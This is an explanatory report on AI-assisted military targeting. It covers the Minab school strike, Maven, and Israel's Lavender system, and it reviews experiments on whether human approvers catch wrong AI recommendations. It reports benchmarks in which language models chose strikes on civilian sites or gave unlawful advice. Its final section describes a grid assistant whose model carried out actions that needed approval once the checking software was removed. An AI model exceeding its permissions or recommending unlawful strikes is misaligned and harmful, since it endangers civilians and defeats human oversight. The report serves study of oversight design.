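According to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026), two officials told reporters that the US military's preliminary inquiry found the United States had carried out the attack. In July, the Associated Press reported that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released the findings (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

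A general from outside Central Command took over the inquiry. Lawmakers say the general submitted a first version of the report in April and that Central Command has held it since, according to Egypt Independent. An official told KEYT that the report was delayed because the failures went back years and involved several layers. The report was still unpublished on 23 October.

The official explanation so far is outdated data and human error. The New York Times reported in March that officials thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also cites sources who blame people. Reviewers with old information had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared new satellite images with earlier ones, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison. According to The Decoder's summary,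 the Los Angeles Times found that an intelligence analyst had noticed the changes at the site and flagged them in 2019, but the note did not reach the people who needed it, partly because the military's systems were not connected.

Other reports describe a larger role for AI. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Klare describes a preliminary Central Command assessment that the site was added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but he also writes that AI's role is unclear. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether staff had used Maven to identify the school as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right,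 but AI could still have recommended the target.

These accounts can fit together. If the official database still listed the building as a naval facility, Maven could have recommended it without misreading anything, and reviewers who checked the same database would have found the outdated entry and missed the error. Shanahan, who stressed that he had few facts about the case, thinks the school was a deliberate target from an existing list and that AI was not the root cause. He suggested that AI might in future flag conflicts between military records and ordinary online maps.

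EconoTimes reports that the UN mission found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, which is an investigative finding, not a conviction. On the duty of precaution, a public website and a wall visible from space for about a decade suggest that more checking was feasible, though investigators would need to establish who had access to which information.

Central Command has since changed its procedures. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes to Maven. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Staff also use more public information and refresh planned targets before a strike. But Maven cannot correct the military's official databases, so a flagged error may remain there until a person changes the entry.

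At a hearing in Washington on 16 September, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to secure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The official record, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists Feldstein and four other witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. It lists no serving Pentagon official whom the members could question about current procedures.

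### Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems

The commission's record also includes Yuval Abraham's April 2024 article in +972 Magazine, which made Lavender widely known. Lavender helps identify people suspected of belonging to Hamas or another armed group, and Gospel suggests buildings and other structures to attack. Georgia Tech (2026) classes both as decision-support systems. Tech Brew reports that a former Israeli chief of staff said one of Israel's AI systems could generate around 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 per year previously.

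Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham anonymously that Lavender had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their fighting ranks. According to the officers, the army approved this routine after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding Lavender right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 were wrongly marked.

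Feldstein cited a 10% error rate for strikes that used these systems, but Abraham's figure was for errors in identifying militants. A correctly identified militant may be somewhere else when the bomb falls, and a strike on the right person can also kill a family. The share of strikes that went wrong could therefore be quite different from 10%.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It said that Lavender is a database for comparing intelligence sources, and that analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. The military's and officers' accounts differ partly because the military described what its rules require, while the officers described what they and their colleagues did under pressure. Without records of individual reviews, outsiders cannot establish how common the 20-second check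 was.

Later reporting focused more on the limits that commanders set. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that an Israeli order on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike and widened the range of targets they could attack. The military acknowledged that its rules changed after the Hamas attack that day but said its forces acted lawfully. Abraham's sources had also said that the number of people counted as suspected militants depended on the threshold the army chose.

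Some of the responsibility lies with the people who set the score threshold and the limit on civilian deaths, because they made those decisions in advance for a whole class of strikes. A reviewer who spent an hour on each name could still have approved a strike expected to kill fifteen neighbours, because the order allowed it. The software did not set these limits, but a permissive limit matters more when software supplies thousands of names to apply it to, so it is hard to judge the system's speed separately from the commanders' choices. Shanahan fully expects that Israel has used versions of these systems against Iran, while Feldstein has heard only anecdotal reports of this.

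### What outsiders cannot check

A log of each approval could settle several of these disputes if it recorded what the software suggested, which version made the suggestion, what evidence the reviewer opened and for how long, and whether the commander rejected the target. No such log is public for Iran or Gaza. Feldstein said the error rate for the Iran campaign either was classified or had never been measured. He and Shanahan both want a review after the war, and Shanahan would compare people alone, machines alone and the two together.

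The suppliers may know little more than the public. Amodei could not say whether the strike on the Minab school had involved Anthropic's tools.

Armed forces have good reasons to keep some of this secret. An enemy who knew which signals led Maven to label a truck as a launcher could disguise its launchers or make ordinary trucks look like them. Those reasons do not apply to aggregate figures, such as the median review time or the share of nominations that commanders rejected. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still proposing what lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians.

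The military's own records may also be inadequate. According to Tech Policy Press, when critics asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the department said it was not possible to determine whether AI had been used. If that is accurate, even an inspector with full clearance could not find out what part the software played in those deaths.

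## Do human approvers catch the system's errors?

There are no public records of individual approvals, so the best evidence on whether people notice wrong recommendations comes from experiments, where researchers know which advice is wrong. The results vary widely. Army cadets identifying aircraft followed about 8% of the wrong advice. In a simulation of drone strikes, participants switched to a robot's answer in 58% to 67% of the cases where it disagreed with them, although its advice was random. The cadets could check the advice against a picture and a guide, while the participants in the drone simulation had to rely on their memory of what they had briefly seen.

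### The West Point experiment

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who took part in May 2025, with 702 members of the public from a 2022 survey in nine countries. To make the public sample resemble the cadets, the researchers kept only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. A guide told them what to look for in the taper of the wings, the wing tips and the tail. They practised five times with feedback, then completed ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they gave a first answer, received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then keep or change their answer. The experiment randomly varied which adviser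 they got, whether the text described it as extensively tested or still in training, and whether its advice was right. The wording was otherwise identical, so the experiment tested how people respond to advice labelled as coming from an AI, not how good any real AI is.

The main results cover AI advice in the five easier rounds. In the harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden, so participants could not verify the advice.

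| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected right advice, as the study counts it | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Share of wrong advice followed, after adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |

"Following" means changing an answer to match the advice. The 3.9% and 9.0% appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including the half or so in which the AI was right and could not mislead anyone. Leaving out those rounds roughly doubles the rates, with the 3.9% becoming about 8% (20 mistakes in about 258 rounds). The adjusted figures come from the 870 rounds in which the AI was wrong, and they account for differences in age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI. They are more useful to a commander because they estimate how often an approver goes along with the system when it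 is wrong. They are also uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of 4.4–12.1% for the cadets and 15.0–21.3% for the public.

The study seems to count every unchanged answer as a rejection of the AI's advice, even when the participant had already given the right answer and the AI agreed. If the AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' rounds, the 229 rejections recorded would be almost 90% of them, but in most of these the cadet's first answer was probably already right, since cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right. If they were equally accurate later, about 59 of the 258 first answers were wrong, and the cadets corrected 29 of them after the AI's advice. They would then have used good advice about half the time they needed it.

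Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from people's confidence in their own answers. They still treat the similar percentages as evidence that cadets are no less prone to algorithm aversion than the public, but the data give little support for a conclusion either way.

### Why did the cadets do better?

Military education is a plausible explanation, since West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and about decisions with serious consequences. But people were not randomly assigned to that education, and the two groups differed in other ways. The academy selects its students, and only 45% of the cadets invited took part. Men made up 72% of the cadets and 43% of the public sample. The cadets attended an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. Many people also first used chatbots in the three years between the surveys.

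Members of the public got only 52% of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice that may be more accurate. The gap between the groups remained after adjusting for practice scores, but five rounds measure each person's ability only roughly.

Knowledge of AI does not seem to explain the gap either. Cadets scored 0.41 on a 0-to-1 index of AI background, against 0.25 for the public, but within the study the index did not predict who would follow wrong advice. The larger survey from which the public sample came, however, did find a relationship between AI background and reliance on AI advice. That survey, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal publication 2024), tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. People with the least AI background changed their answer after AI advice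 an estimated 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with somewhat more background and dropped to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as beginner's overconfidence, in which a little knowledge makes people trust AI too much and further knowledge corrects this.

However, the curve counts every changed answer, and about half of the advice was right, so someone who changes a quarter of their answers may be using the AI well. The nine-country study is therefore better evidence about whom AI advice influences than about who makes mistakes because of it. It also found that people changed their answers more often in harder rounds and less often if they had done well in practice. They were most willing to follow a human analyst with extensive testing and training, but if the adviser was still in training, they preferred the AI.

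The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when told the adviser was well tested as when told it was in training. It made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a person. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible if the description is true, but it would make cadets vulnerable to a supplier that exaggerates its test results.

The West Point study could not test whether people miss a problem when the machine raises no alert, because participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice. Grid operators in Ohio made this kind of mistake in 2003, when their alarm system was silent. The survey also took cadets about 12 minutes and earned them very little course credit. Officers who review targets for a whole shift might become less careful, or more careful because lives depend on them. Kahn and colleagues recommend similar tests with non-commissioned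 officers and with mid- and late-career officers.

### What happens when people cannot check the advice

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave people a much more uncertain task. Participants saw eight grey images for 650 milliseconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. After they answered, a robot agreed or disagreed at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had introduced itself as fallible.

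The first experiment used 135 people from a university, and the second 423 people online.

| | University | Online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed, almost everyone kept their answer. People who switched to the robot's answer had been less sure of their first answer than those who didn't. Many of those who switched were still unsure afterwards, so they seem to have deferred to the robot without being convinced. Making the robot more humanlike had a small effect. People changed their answers 65% of the time even with a plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box.

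These percentages count only disagreements, so they can't be compared directly with the West Point figures, which cover all wrong advice. If participants in the West Point study were as accurate in the main rounds as in practice, wrong AI advice led the cadets to abandon a right answer roughly 10% of the time, and the public roughly 35%. Participants in the drone simulation still deferred much more often. That study differed in its participants, task and robot, so the lack of evidence to check is only one possible cause, though the link between low confidence and giving in supports that explanation.

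Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military procedures for identifying targets. Analysts can usually call up more images or ask a colleague. But some real decisions are closer to the simulation. An air-defence officer with seconds left and one unclear radar track cannot check much either, and a reviewer with an outdated database may have no information that contradicts the machine's output.

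### What soldiers say about trusting AI

Surveys of soldiers suggest more caution than the drone simulation did. Kahn and colleagues cite work by Paul Lushenko, including a 2024 study with Robert Sparrow of US cadets' attitudes and a 2025 experiment on trust within the US military. They take it to show that some military samples trust AI in theory but have a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI". Similarly, the West Point cadets were more excited about AI than the public but also more worried about its dangers, and more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is generally more accurate than people.

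*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in military settings, gave some participants advice from a robot and others from a person. Those advised by the robot often questioned its moral authority. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None reported following the robot blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons, such as saving more lives.

Such statements are weak evidence of independence. People can find reasons for a choice after advice has influenced it, and they may not notice the influence. A soldier may also reject a computer's moral advice and still trust it to identify what is in a picture. To find out whether its approvers catch errors, an armed force has to give them wrong recommendations in tests and count how many they approve.

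Long use of a system can also affect people's judgement when they work without it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports three experiments in which people classified images with or without help from a biased AI. In one, people who had used the AI made its characteristic errors just as often after the researchers took it away. They also carried the bias over to ambiguous images. This suggests that they had learnt a wrong rule from the AI. Operators who practise regularly without a tool, so that they can take over if it fails, may therefore keep their manual skill but still repeat the tool's mistakes.

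### Does adding a person make decisions more accurate?

An approver can catch a machine's errors and still make the overall results worse by overruling it when it is right. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) examined this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis that statistically combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

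Each result is given as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. For decision tasks, where people choose between fixed options, this second gap was 0.27.

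The outcome depended strongly on who was better at the task. Where people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI alone was better, adding a person cost 0.54. One of the underlying experiments shows the difference:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

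Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a grid operator who knows the network well could improve on a mediocre switching tool, while an officer who struggles to interpret radar tracks may only add errors to a good classifier's output.

In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with their earlier analysis. It combined 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. These checks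 may have missed some of the agents' mistakes, but a large distortion is unlikely because the results closely match those from 2024, when people did that work.

Both sides in the dispute over human approval can use these findings. An armed force or utility that must keep a person in charge should compare that person's performance with and without AI, and on average AI improves it. But adding a human approver to a system that already outperforms people reduces accuracy on average, which is the best evidence for those who think approval does more harm than good.

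However, the results behind these averages varied widely between experiments, and few of the tasks resembled a strike or a switching order. Most measures of accuracy also count all mistakes equally, though accidentally bombing a school is much worse than leaving a command post standing for another day. An approver who lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if they prevent the worst mistakes, but the meta-analyses did not measure whether approvers do this.

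None of the experiments described above focused on certified operators of power grids, reactors or air traffic. Such operators may resist wrong advice better because they know their equipment, or less well if the tool is so reliable that they rarely have reason to doubt it.

### How often is the advice wrong?

How useful an approver is also depends on how many errors the system makes. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested whether language models choose lawful targets in 90 simulated crises. In each simulation, one model played all six countries for 14 turns. Each country could take three actions per turn from a list of 30, half of which were strikes. Five of the strike options targeted purely civilian sites, such as a hospital or a refugee camp.

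Google's Gemini 2.5 chose at least one civilian strike in 16.7% of its runs, OpenAI's GPT-4o in about a third and Meta's Llama 3.1 in 66.7%. Llama averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per run, or about 1.4% of its choices if the six countries used all 252 actions available to them. A model that seldom recommends something unlawful can therefore still do so in most crises, because it makes so many recommendations. The strikes the models chose on civilian and dual-use targets also became more harmful on average as the crises went on.

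Drinkall notes that offering so many strikes may have encouraged aggression. The models also acted as governments rather than as advisers to a commander, and no people played the same crises for comparison. All three models are now old.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in January and February 2026 on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. The researchers disguised names and places, and military lawyers wrote checklists for judging the answers. The leading closed models gave lawful recommendations in 85% to 92% of the situations where a legal limit applied. Three small models that can run on a laptop did so in 31% to 38.5%, and compressing one of them reduced its score from 31% to 7.5%. This matters for units that expect to lose their radio link and want a model on their own equipment. Most violations seemed to occur because the model had not recognised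 that a legal limit applied, so its answer would give an approver no warning.

The scores have two weaknesses. The scenarios contain legal dilemmas by design, so the 8% to 15% failure rate does not measure how often everyday recommendations would be unlawful. The three AI models that graded the answers were also among the nine tested. In *ARMOR 2025* (2026), which tests knowledge of military rules, stronger models from around 2024 already scored above 93% in most categories. Knowing a rule appears to be easier than noticing that it applies in a complicated situation.

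Planning is harder still. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on mission analysis, in which a military staff reads orders, intelligence and legal documents to work out what the problem is before anyone proposes a plan. Experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and 1,257 requirements that a good brief should meet. The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, met 62% of them. Models met 58% of the requirements when a single document stated the answer, but only 33% when they had to infer it.

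About 60% of the failures were omissions. For example, one packet named seven partner governments, but the model's brief mentioned only "willing regional partners". An omission leaves no false sentence for an approver to notice, so finding it means going back to the documents, which is the work the tool is supposed to save. Each brief also contained three to five of the mistakes that the experts had listed in advance, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact.

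Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not have human planners write briefs, because one brief takes a team a week or more, so it is unclear whether people would do better. An AI model graded the briefs, and its grades matched those of four qualified planners about as often as the planners' grades matched each other's, which was only moderately often. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, which develops planning tools for the US military, but the results are not favourable to such tools.

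### How many wrong recommendations get through?

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 5% of them are wrong. The approver must find the 50 wrong recommendations among 950 right ones. Real error rates depend on the task, and Israeli officers reportedly accepted a rate of about 10% for Lavender.

| Assumption about the approvers | Wrong recommendations approved, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| They judge first, then switch to 8–18% of the wrong advice | 4–9 |
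| The same, but their own mistakes also count | 16–33 |
| They form no view first and accept 58–67% of the wrong advice | 29–34 |
| They approve everything | 50 |

The top row uses the adjusted West Point figures, with the cadets at the low end and the public at the high end. It is the most optimistic estimate because it counts only people who changed a right answer to a wrong one and leaves out those who had already made the same mistake as the AI. If people were wrong as often as they were in practice (23% of the time for cadets and 48% for the public), another 12 to 24 wrong recommendations would get through.

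The third row matters most for real systems. In both the West Point and the drone experiments, people gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, but an air-defence officer whose screen already labels an aircraft "probably hostile" sees the machine's answer first. None of these experiments measured how often people accept wrong advice in that position, so the row uses the rates from the drone simulation instead. The true share could be lower for an officer with good evidence and time to study it, or close to 100% if the approver checks only the same faulty database that the system used.

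The number of errors that get through rises in proportion to the system's error rate, so every figure in the table doubles if the system is wrong 10% of the time. A better system would produce fewer errors, but approvers might catch a smaller share of them. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. About half of the advice in the West Point study was wrong, so the study may overstate the share of errors approvers would catch from a system that is right 95% of the time.

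Approvers also reject correct recommendations. On the same rough estimates, cadets ended up with a wrong answer in about 12% of the rounds in which the AI was right. At these rates, approvers would stop 34 of the 50 wrong recommendations but also block about 110 of the 950 correct ones, raising the total number of mistakes from 50 to about 126. Approvers who knew that the system was 95% accurate would probably overrule it less, so they would block fewer correct recommendations but let more wrong ones through.

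With these figures, human approval is worthwhile only if acting on a wrong recommendation is more than about three times as bad as rejecting a right one. Striking a building that turns out to be a school is surely more than three times as bad as calling off a valid strike. A grid operator who rejects a good switching plan may lose only a few minutes finding another. But for a ship under missile attack, each wrongly rejected recommendation could let a missile through, and requiring approval could lead to more deaths than it prevents.

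## How can a system support a decision without making it?

Even a person who catches every wrong recommendation can choose only from the options the software presents. If a planning tool has found twelve possible targets, discarded nine and ranked the other three, the commander who approves the top one has made only the last of several choices. Designers can leave more of those choices to people in various ways, but most of the evidence on these methods comes from medicine and laboratory tasks, so it applies only loosely to command posts and control rooms.

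### Moving human choices earlier

Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, call final human approval of lethal force a solution "as obvious as it is wrong". They argue that it comes far too late, because algorithms may already have positioned forces and prioritised targets in ways that restrict the commander. They also reject human approval at every intermediate step, because it would sacrifice the speed and scope that make AI attractive. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that operators carefully review each AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle, which is close to the step-by-step approval that Annett and Giordano reject.

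Annett and Giordano want the software to apply the commander's intent from the start. A commander who needs a bridge intact could have the planning tool exclude strikes on it before it ranks the options, so that no such strike reaches the approval screen. They describe this with an analogy from signal processing. A system's possible behaviour, A(ƒ), ranges from slow-changing elements, such as the mission's purpose, to quick reactions to local events. A weighting function, W(ƒ), preserves the slow elements and strengthens or dampens the quick ones. The result, S(ƒ), is the behaviour that occurs.

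Their diagnosis is convincing, but an engineer cannot learn from the analogy how to turn "keep civilian harm low" into a weight, and the essay includes no tests. Whoever sets the weights partly determines every later decision, so that person needs decision authority too. A commander who cannot see which options a constraint removed will not notice when it removes the wrong ones. In their April essay, Annett and Giordano also call for mandatory human checkpoints at set escalation thresholds and decision logs that others can audit. Early guidance therefore works best when combined with later approval.

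### Having the person judge first

The air-defence display could show the track, transponder signal and flight plan, and prompt the officer for a provisional identity before revealing the label "probably hostile".

In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) tested this order on trainee teachers, who chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in twelve classroom scenarios. Half of the AI's recommendations were misleading. On those, compared with trainees who saw the recommendation first, those who judged first had 1.9 times the odds of a correct final answer and 60% lower odds of copying the bad advice completely. When the advice was right, they did slightly worse. This could be chance, but the study was too small to rule out a real loss. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports a similar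 benefit in two experiments on legal judgements, in which people judged more accurately before they saw incorrect AI support than after.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a skin-diagnosis experiment with nearly 800 participants, in which even physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, found a different pattern among 70 doctors. Those who saw the AI's diagnosis first scored 85% on average, and those who made their own judgement first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored slightly higher than either group, so seeing its advice early was less risky than it would be with a weaker system.

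The trial also showed that people's views can influence the AI's output. When doctors entered their views first, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of their diagnoses in 48% of the cases checked, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A system should therefore compute its answer before it receives the officer's, because otherwise the officer may mistake a repetition of their own view for independent confirmation.

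Judging before seeing the AI's advice takes time and can make people stubborn. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of confidence in a first answer cut the odds of adopting conflicting AI advice by about 42%, which helps only if the first answer was right. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier work in which users found the most effective methods of this kind frustrating. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant study in which three such methods did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

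Making their own judgement before seeing the system's advice did not protect participants in the drone simulation from being swayed by it, as they had no further information to check. The method is better suited to a grid operator who has eight minutes and a separate network model than to an officer who has only one blurred track.

### Showing several options and the case against each

Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, define "evaluative AI" as presenting competing hypotheses with the evidence for and against each. The system gives no single recommendation. For an unidentified aircraft, the screen might list an attacker, an airliner avoiding a storm and a friendly aircraft with a faulty transponder. As evidence against "attacker", it would note that the aircraft is climbing along a civil route.

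*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) found that this design reduced over-reliance on the AI to 53%, from 74% with plain recommendations, without taking longer. Under-reliance was somewhat higher, at 24% compared with 18%.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a set of words contained a given theme, with or without help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy was about the same with a recommendation, with tools for exploring the evidence, or with no help. But people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence before answering "yes", and knowledge of the task did not prevent this. If air-defence officers reacted in the same way to "hostile" labels, they would wrongly identify more civilian aircraft as hostile, even if their overall accuracy stayed the same. Exploring the evidence without a recommendation avoided the shift but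 took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds with a simple recommendation. An officer with 55 seconds to judge one aircraft could just manage that, but not if two were approaching.

More options do not always lead to better decisions. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical care physicians difficult cases and AI advice that was often poor.

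| What the physicians saw | Optimal treatments chosen |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 47.1% |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% |

The only statistically significant difference was between the single recommendation and the options to avoid. Physicians who always followed the single recommendation would have chosen well 31.8% of the time. Many instead moved to a neighbouring treatment, which suggests they used the advice as a starting point for their own reasoning. Some who saw several options complained that the AI gave opposing recommendations with similar confidence.

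A list of three switching plans may only confuse a grid operator unless it explains what would make one plan better than another. The operator should also be able to add a plan and test it in the same way. Corbett (2026), in *AGAMOTTO*, describes US Army research on simulation tools that would let commanders explore courses of action during live operations. Such tools could test commanders' own plans as well as those the software generates. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) leaves open how best to group the generated plans and how the decision-maker should interact with the system. Grouping matters because two plans under one heading may look like a single choice.

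### Sources, dates and uncertainty

A reviewer can check a claim more easily if the evidence for it is on the same screen. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI's fact-checking verdicts. They could open the underlying documents within the task, and they rated these the most useful source of information whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less when they also had a written explanation. In an earlier study the paper cites, people opened links to outside sources only 22–28% of the time.

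An AI's explanations are a poor substitute for evidence. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* found that adding explanations to an AI's prediction raised people's confidence but not their accuracy. Five studies cited in *AI Watchdog* found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone.

Each fact also needs the date someone last verified it, which may be much earlier than the date the software retrieved it. If the official account of the Minab strike is right, a date beside the entry "naval facility" could have given reviewers a reason to look for newer images. For a grid, an age of seconds may matter. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes a control-room assistant in which the language model cannot write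 numbers into its answers. Separate software inserts each figure from the measurements or calculations, with its unit and time. Without that software, only 39.2% of the model's answers had numbers that the data supported.

*Visible Reasoning* (2026) describes a design that lets users exclude a source and generate the advice again. This would reveal, for example, that a building is on a target list only because of one old database entry. The only evidence so far is thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from 50 people who tried the design, so it is still unknown whether it helps users catch errors.

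Statements of uncertainty have to help people tell good advice from bad. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews research in which hedged wording made people accept less advice without making them more accurate. Percentages can mislead too, although *Learning to Trust* (2026) found that people learned through experience with the system to correct for AI confidence scores that were too high, too low or even reversed. Control-room staff can get such experience from daily forecasts, but a targeting team may not find out for months, if ever, that a label was wrong.

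A system can also withhold advice when its answer would be unreliable. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding predictions partly offset the harm from inaccurate AI in clinical decisions. But clinicians who knew that the AI had withheld its prediction missed significantly more conditions. They may have taken the missing prediction to mean that nothing was wrong, as the Ohio grid operators did when their alarms failed. A message such as "No advice: this radar type was not in the tests" is therefore safer than a blank space.

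### Independent checks and limits on the rate

For grave actions, a second person can check the first. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a procedure in which a person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, another person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. If each person is right with probability p and the AI with probability q, and their errors are independent, the procedure is right with probability

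pq + p²(1 − q) + p(1 − p)q.

With people at 80% and the AI at 90%, this gives 92.8%, better than either alone.

Berger and colleagues applied the procedure to ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions. On average, it did 4.45 percentage points better than the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. It needed the tiebreaker in 22% to 49% of cases. But when the AI was wrong, the procedure did about 12 percentage points worse than the usual arrangement, because the tiebreaker often made the same mistake as the AI.

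That weakness matters for strikes because, in the 80% and 90% example, the person and the AI are both wrong in 2% of cases, and nobody looks at those again. A targeting staff could require a second check even when the first reviewer and the AI agree, and treat disagreement as a reason to get new evidence before firing. This would lose some valid targets. The second reviewer also needs a different source of data. The commander who approved the Vincennes's request had no live data of his own. Assessing a strike's effects also calls for a different source. Annett and Giordano warn that commanders who rely on the data systems that informed the decision may mistake a consistent model for the truth.

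Checks fail if recommendations arrive faster than people can review them. Four analysts who need ten minutes for each target can review 24 an hour. If the software nominates 60, either the queue grows by 36 targets an hour or the average review shrinks to four minutes. A rate limit releases a new nomination only when an analyst is free. Military Strategy Magazine illustrates the lack of such a limit in a fictional scene, where an officer who is questioning one alert receives another, then strike orders that a planning AI has drafted without being asked. The system issuing the alerts also displays a warning that delay raises the risk to NATO forces by 42% a minute.

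A limit on nominations is practical for planned targets, but an air-defence unit cannot postpone its review of incoming aircraft, so it needs more officers or a different procedure when several approach at once. A limit also makes some nominations wait, so either a person or the software must decide which come first. If the software ranks them, its ranking determines which targets people examine while there is still time to act.

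### Withholding permission and rehearsing the stop

A read-only connection prevents a tool from acting. A less restrictive method lets the tool propose actions but requires a person to approve each one before it is carried out. For example, Mylonas and colleagues built an assistant that works on a digital twin, a computer model of the Greek transmission grid that uses real measurements. The language model can only propose actions from a fixed list. Separate software checks each proposal, limits the number of steps and blocks anything with outside effects until the operator approves it. Each approval works once, for one user and one exact action, so the model cannot use it to carry out a different action.

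Mylonas and colleagues ran 1,416 tests with four language models, some with deliberately hostile inputs, and the checking software enforced the rules every time. When they removed the software, the same model carried out all 45 of the actions that needed approval without getting it. The checks added only 12 to 16 milliseconds per request. These results are strong evidence that the technical barrier works, but the tests did not measure whether an operator asked for approval would notice a bad proposal.

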